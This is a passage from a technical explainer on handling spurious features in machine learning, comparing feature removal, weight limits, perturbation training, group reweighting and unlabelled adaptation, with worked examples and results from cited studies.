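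Subbaswamy and colleagues recall a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital often sent these patients straight to intensive care, which improved their chances. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to admit, that care would no longer have been automatic, and the model would have underestimated the danger. Such an abrupt change can't be predicted from past variation if the admission policy was the same throughout the data. Adding each patient's intensive-care status as an input could have solved the problem, because given that status, the relationship between asthma and death no longer depends on the admission policy.

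In *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) prove that using stable information can even make the worst case worse. To see how, suppose 20% of patients have a disease. On a fresh sample, a test flags every sick patient and a quarter of the healthy ones, while on an old sample its result is random. These properties never change, but hospitals differ in whose samples get old.

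A model that uses the test result and the sample's age, and treats age as unrelated to disease, predicts a 50% risk for a flagged fresh sample, 0% for an unflagged fresh one and 20% for an old one. This model does worst at a hospital where all samples from sick patients are old and all samples from healthy patients are fresh. Its average squared error there is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.178. A model that ignores the test and predicts 20% for everyone has an error of 0.16 there.

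Liu and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. Some features, like the age of the sample, respond to the answer in a way that can change, and they can influence other features, like the test result. If the answer doesn't directly affect any of those other features, using all the stable information gives the lowest worst-case error. Otherwise, they estimate the worst-case error of each candidate set of features and choose the set with the lowest.

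### Perturbation training as a substitute

A developer can limit the weight on s only if they know which feature s is. Perturbation training doesn't require this knowledge, but Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) show in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that it can make a model rely more on spurious features.

They analyse linear regression in which only the core features affect the answer and the spurious features are correlated with them. For a model with weights θ, the worst squared error on an input x is

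(|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖)².

The term ε‖θ‖ is the furthest that a permitted perturbation can move the prediction. It depends on the size of the weights and the norm used to measure the perturbation, but not on which features are spurious. Training can therefore reduce it by moving weight from core features to spurious ones.

Suppose s equals z or 3z in the training data. The models in this table then fit the data equally well, but an adversary can move their predictions by different amounts.

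| Limit on the adversary | All weight on z | Half on z, half on s | All weight on a tripled s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change over all features (ℓ1) | ε | 0.50ε | 0.33ε |
| Straight-line distance (ℓ2) | ε | 0.71ε | 0.33ε |
| Change in each feature (ℓ∞) | ε | ε | 0.33ε |

Splitting the weight between z and s makes the model harder to attack under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it helps only if s is on a larger scale than z. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Training with the ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit increased reliance on spurious features, while training with the ℓ∞ limit did so only when those features were on a larger scale. With strong ℓ1 training, the spurious features' share of the squared weights approached their share of all features (60% if three of five features are spurious).

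If all the quantities are normally distributed, the same formula gives a different result for the blood tests. Without perturbations, s has four times the weight of z. Under an ℓ2 limit, this ratio falls towards 1 as ε grows, until both weights reach zero. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it stays at 4. So perturbation training can reduce reliance on a spurious feature that starts with a large weight, but in this example s never gets less weight than z.

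If the adversary may change only s, the best weight on s is exactly zero once ε exceeds about 0.89, whereas under a constant shift it never quite reached zero. The adversary does more damage than a constant shift because it can choose a different change for each patient and always push the prediction further from the truth. Perturbation training can therefore reproduce removal, but only if the developer specifies s as the feature to perturb, and in that case deleting s is simpler and comes with a proof.

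### Experiments with perturbation training

Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty image classifiers trained against perturbations, ten with ℓ2 limits and ten with ℓ∞ limits. Using Xiao and colleagues' images with swapped backgrounds, they measured how much less accurate each classifier was on random backgrounds than on backgrounds from the same class. This gap was larger than with ordinary training for nine of the ℓ2 models and five of the ℓ∞ models. When backgrounds were random, one network lost 9.7% of its accuracy after ordinary training and 18.9% after the strongest ℓ2 training.

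The results were similar on Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the training images show land birds on land and water birds on water. All ten ℓ2 models and six of the ℓ∞ models lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than their ordinarily trained counterparts.

Perturbation training also lowers accuracy on normal images, so Moayeri and colleagues checked whether that explained the losses. Under noise and blur, which damage the object and the background alike, accuracy stayed roughly proportional to accuracy on normal images. It fell below that proportion only on photographs of household objects in unusual positions and surroundings, which break the usual correlations.

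A spurious feature can also improve a model's accuracy under attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted small photographs so that the tint usually matched the class, then attacked the trained models on test images with the same correlation. Accuracy under attack rose with the strength of the correlation, by up to four times as much as ordinary accuracy. So high accuracy under attack on data like the training data is not evidence that a model ignores s.

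The effect doesn't always occur. Wang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on data with one core and one spurious feature, then measured accuracy on data in which the two features were unrelated. Training with small ℓ∞ perturbations improved this accuracy when the spurious correlation was moderate, and also when it was strong but the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature separated the classes more clearly, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations reduced accuracy. They used artificial data and acknowledge that it is hard to measure how clearly each feature separates the classes in real images, so a developer can't yet use these conditions to predict the effect on a real system.

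Perturbation training is more useful when image quality is the concern. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) studied patterns that help a network classify medical images but can be reversed by tiny perturbations. To isolate these patterns, they perturbed each training image until a network mistook it for a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the images looked unchanged and mislabelled. A new network trained on them still classified 59% of unperturbed tissue images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so the fragile patterns do carry information about the correct class.

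Training against perturbations suppresses such patterns, which costs accuracy on clean images and helps on degraded ones:

| Images | Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under noise, blur and similar damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue samples | Against perturbations | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Against perturbations | 72.6% | 60.9% |

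Accuracy on damaged inputs improved for four of the five datasets, but not for the pneumonia chest X-rays. Mouton and colleagues tested only artificial damage, which leaves spurious correlations in place. Their results are compatible with those of Moayeri and colleagues, but don't show that the networks would stay accurate at a new hospital whose X-rays carry different metal tokens.

A developer who faces both threats can remove s first and then train the core model against perturbations. Predictions still can't depend on s, but the training may move weight to stand-in features, so the developer should check for those afterwards.

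### Keeping s and rebalancing the groups

Developers can also keep s and rebalance groups defined by s and y, such as water birds on land. Group DRO, the method from the UrbanCars experiments, does this. Reweighting is simpler and makes the rare groups count for more.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether such methods teach a network better features or only better ways of combining them. They replaced the last layer of trained networks with a new one fitted on separate data with equally many examples from each group. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group was originally 68.8% after ordinary training and 90.6% after group DRO. With a new last layer, it was 91.1% and 90.0%. Once both had a new last layer, no group method improved on ordinary training by more than one or two points on any of the six datasets,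 which included toxic comments and chest X-rays.

So ordinary training had already taught the network to recognise the birds, and the problem was mostly how the last layer weighted what the network had learned. Replacing one layer takes much less computation than retraining the whole network, and it needs group labels only for the separate data. With a stronger network, Izmailov and colleagues reached 97% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds, but only 50% on satellite images from different regions of the world.

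Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy for any mixture of the groups, because accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies. If a classifier is right on at least 91% of each group, it stays at 91% or above even if every water bird in use is on land. This guarantee requires the images within each group to resemble the test images, and it doesn't cover images outside the tested groups, such as a bird in a snowfield.

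None of this makes predictions independent of s, because the feature still reaches the network.

### Keeping s and adapting to each setting

A feature that has become unreliable may still be informative. In the worked example from the section on proofs, z matches y 80% of the time, while s may fall to matching y only 10% of the time in use. If this change were known, a model could predict the opposite of s and be right 90% of the time.

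*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows how to detect such a change without any correct answers from the new setting. Suppose z and s agree on 26% of the new inputs. If s is right with probability p, and s and z are independent given y, they agree with probability

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p),

because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Setting this equal to 0.26 gives p = 0.1. The published method does the same with predicted probabilities. It uses the stable model's predictions as provisional labels, learns how s relates to them, corrects for the stable model's known error rate, and combines the two predictions. With enough unlabelled data, the result approaches the best possible classifier for the new setting.

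Unlabelled data can also correct the blood tests. The zero point of the first test doesn't change, so the average of s minus the average of z estimates the shift. Subtracting this estimate from s brings the error back to about 0.17, however large the shift was.

The theorem requires that z predicts y as it did in training, that it has some predictive value in the new setting, and that s and z are independent given y. Without independence, adapting can be worse than removal. Suppose z is still right 80% of the time, and s is right on every input where z is wrong, plus another 26% of all inputs. The two again agree 26% of the time, so the method estimates that s is right 10% of the time and predicts the opposite of s. But s is right 46% of the time, so the adapted model is right only 54% of the time. The unlabelled data can't distinguish this case from the one where s and z are independent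 given y.

In a simulation where the assumptions held, ordinary training reached 9.9% accuracy, a method that used only the stable feature reached 74.9%, and adaptation reached 89.2%, compared with a best possible accuracy of 90%. Adaptation still reached 88.6% in a second simulation, where s and z weren't independent given y. The paper suggests that a weaker condition may be enough, but doesn't identify it. The gains were smaller on real images. Adaptation added two to three points when the new setting was a different style of picture, such as sketches or cartoons. On a set of medical images, all the methods performed about equally well after proper tuning.

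### Comparing the options

The choice depends partly on why s is distrusted. If predictions must not respond to s, or if an adversary can set it freely, removal is the only option here that fits. If s is a useful measurement that drifts, and the size of the drift can be estimated from several sites' data, limiting its weight usually gives a lower error than removing it. Rebalancing suits a developer who can label examples from every group that will occur in use. Adaptation suits one who can collect unlabelled data at each new site and has good reason to think that z and s err independently. Perturbation training addresses a different threat, small changes anywhere in the input.

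| Option | What the developer must know | Guarantee | Distributions it covers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove s as a separate input | Which input is s | Predictions ignore s, so robust error with respect to s equals error | All | Stand-in features carry the same information, or the core features predict poorly |
| Remove s with a learned step | Examples that show what to remove | Robust error exceeds error by at most the step's failure rate, if each loss is 0 or 1 | Those with the measured failure rate | The step misses s in unfamiliar inputs |
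| Limit the weight on s | How far s can shift, and in which directions | An upper limit on average squared error | Those that differ from the training data by a shift within the limit | The shift is larger or of a new kind |
| Train against perturbations | The size and type of change | None from training alone; a certificate covers one input, and a test estimates an average | The test distribution, for the average | The model may rely more on s |
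| Reweight groups or retrain the last layer | s and y for examples from every group | Accuracy no lower than in the worst group, apart from sampling error | All mixtures of the tested groups | New values of s appear, or the inputs within a group change |
| Keep s and adapt | A stable feature, and unlabelled data from each new setting | Approaches the best classifier for that setting as the data grow | Those where z predicts y as in training and is independent of s given y | z and s err together, or avoid erring together, more often than independence implies |
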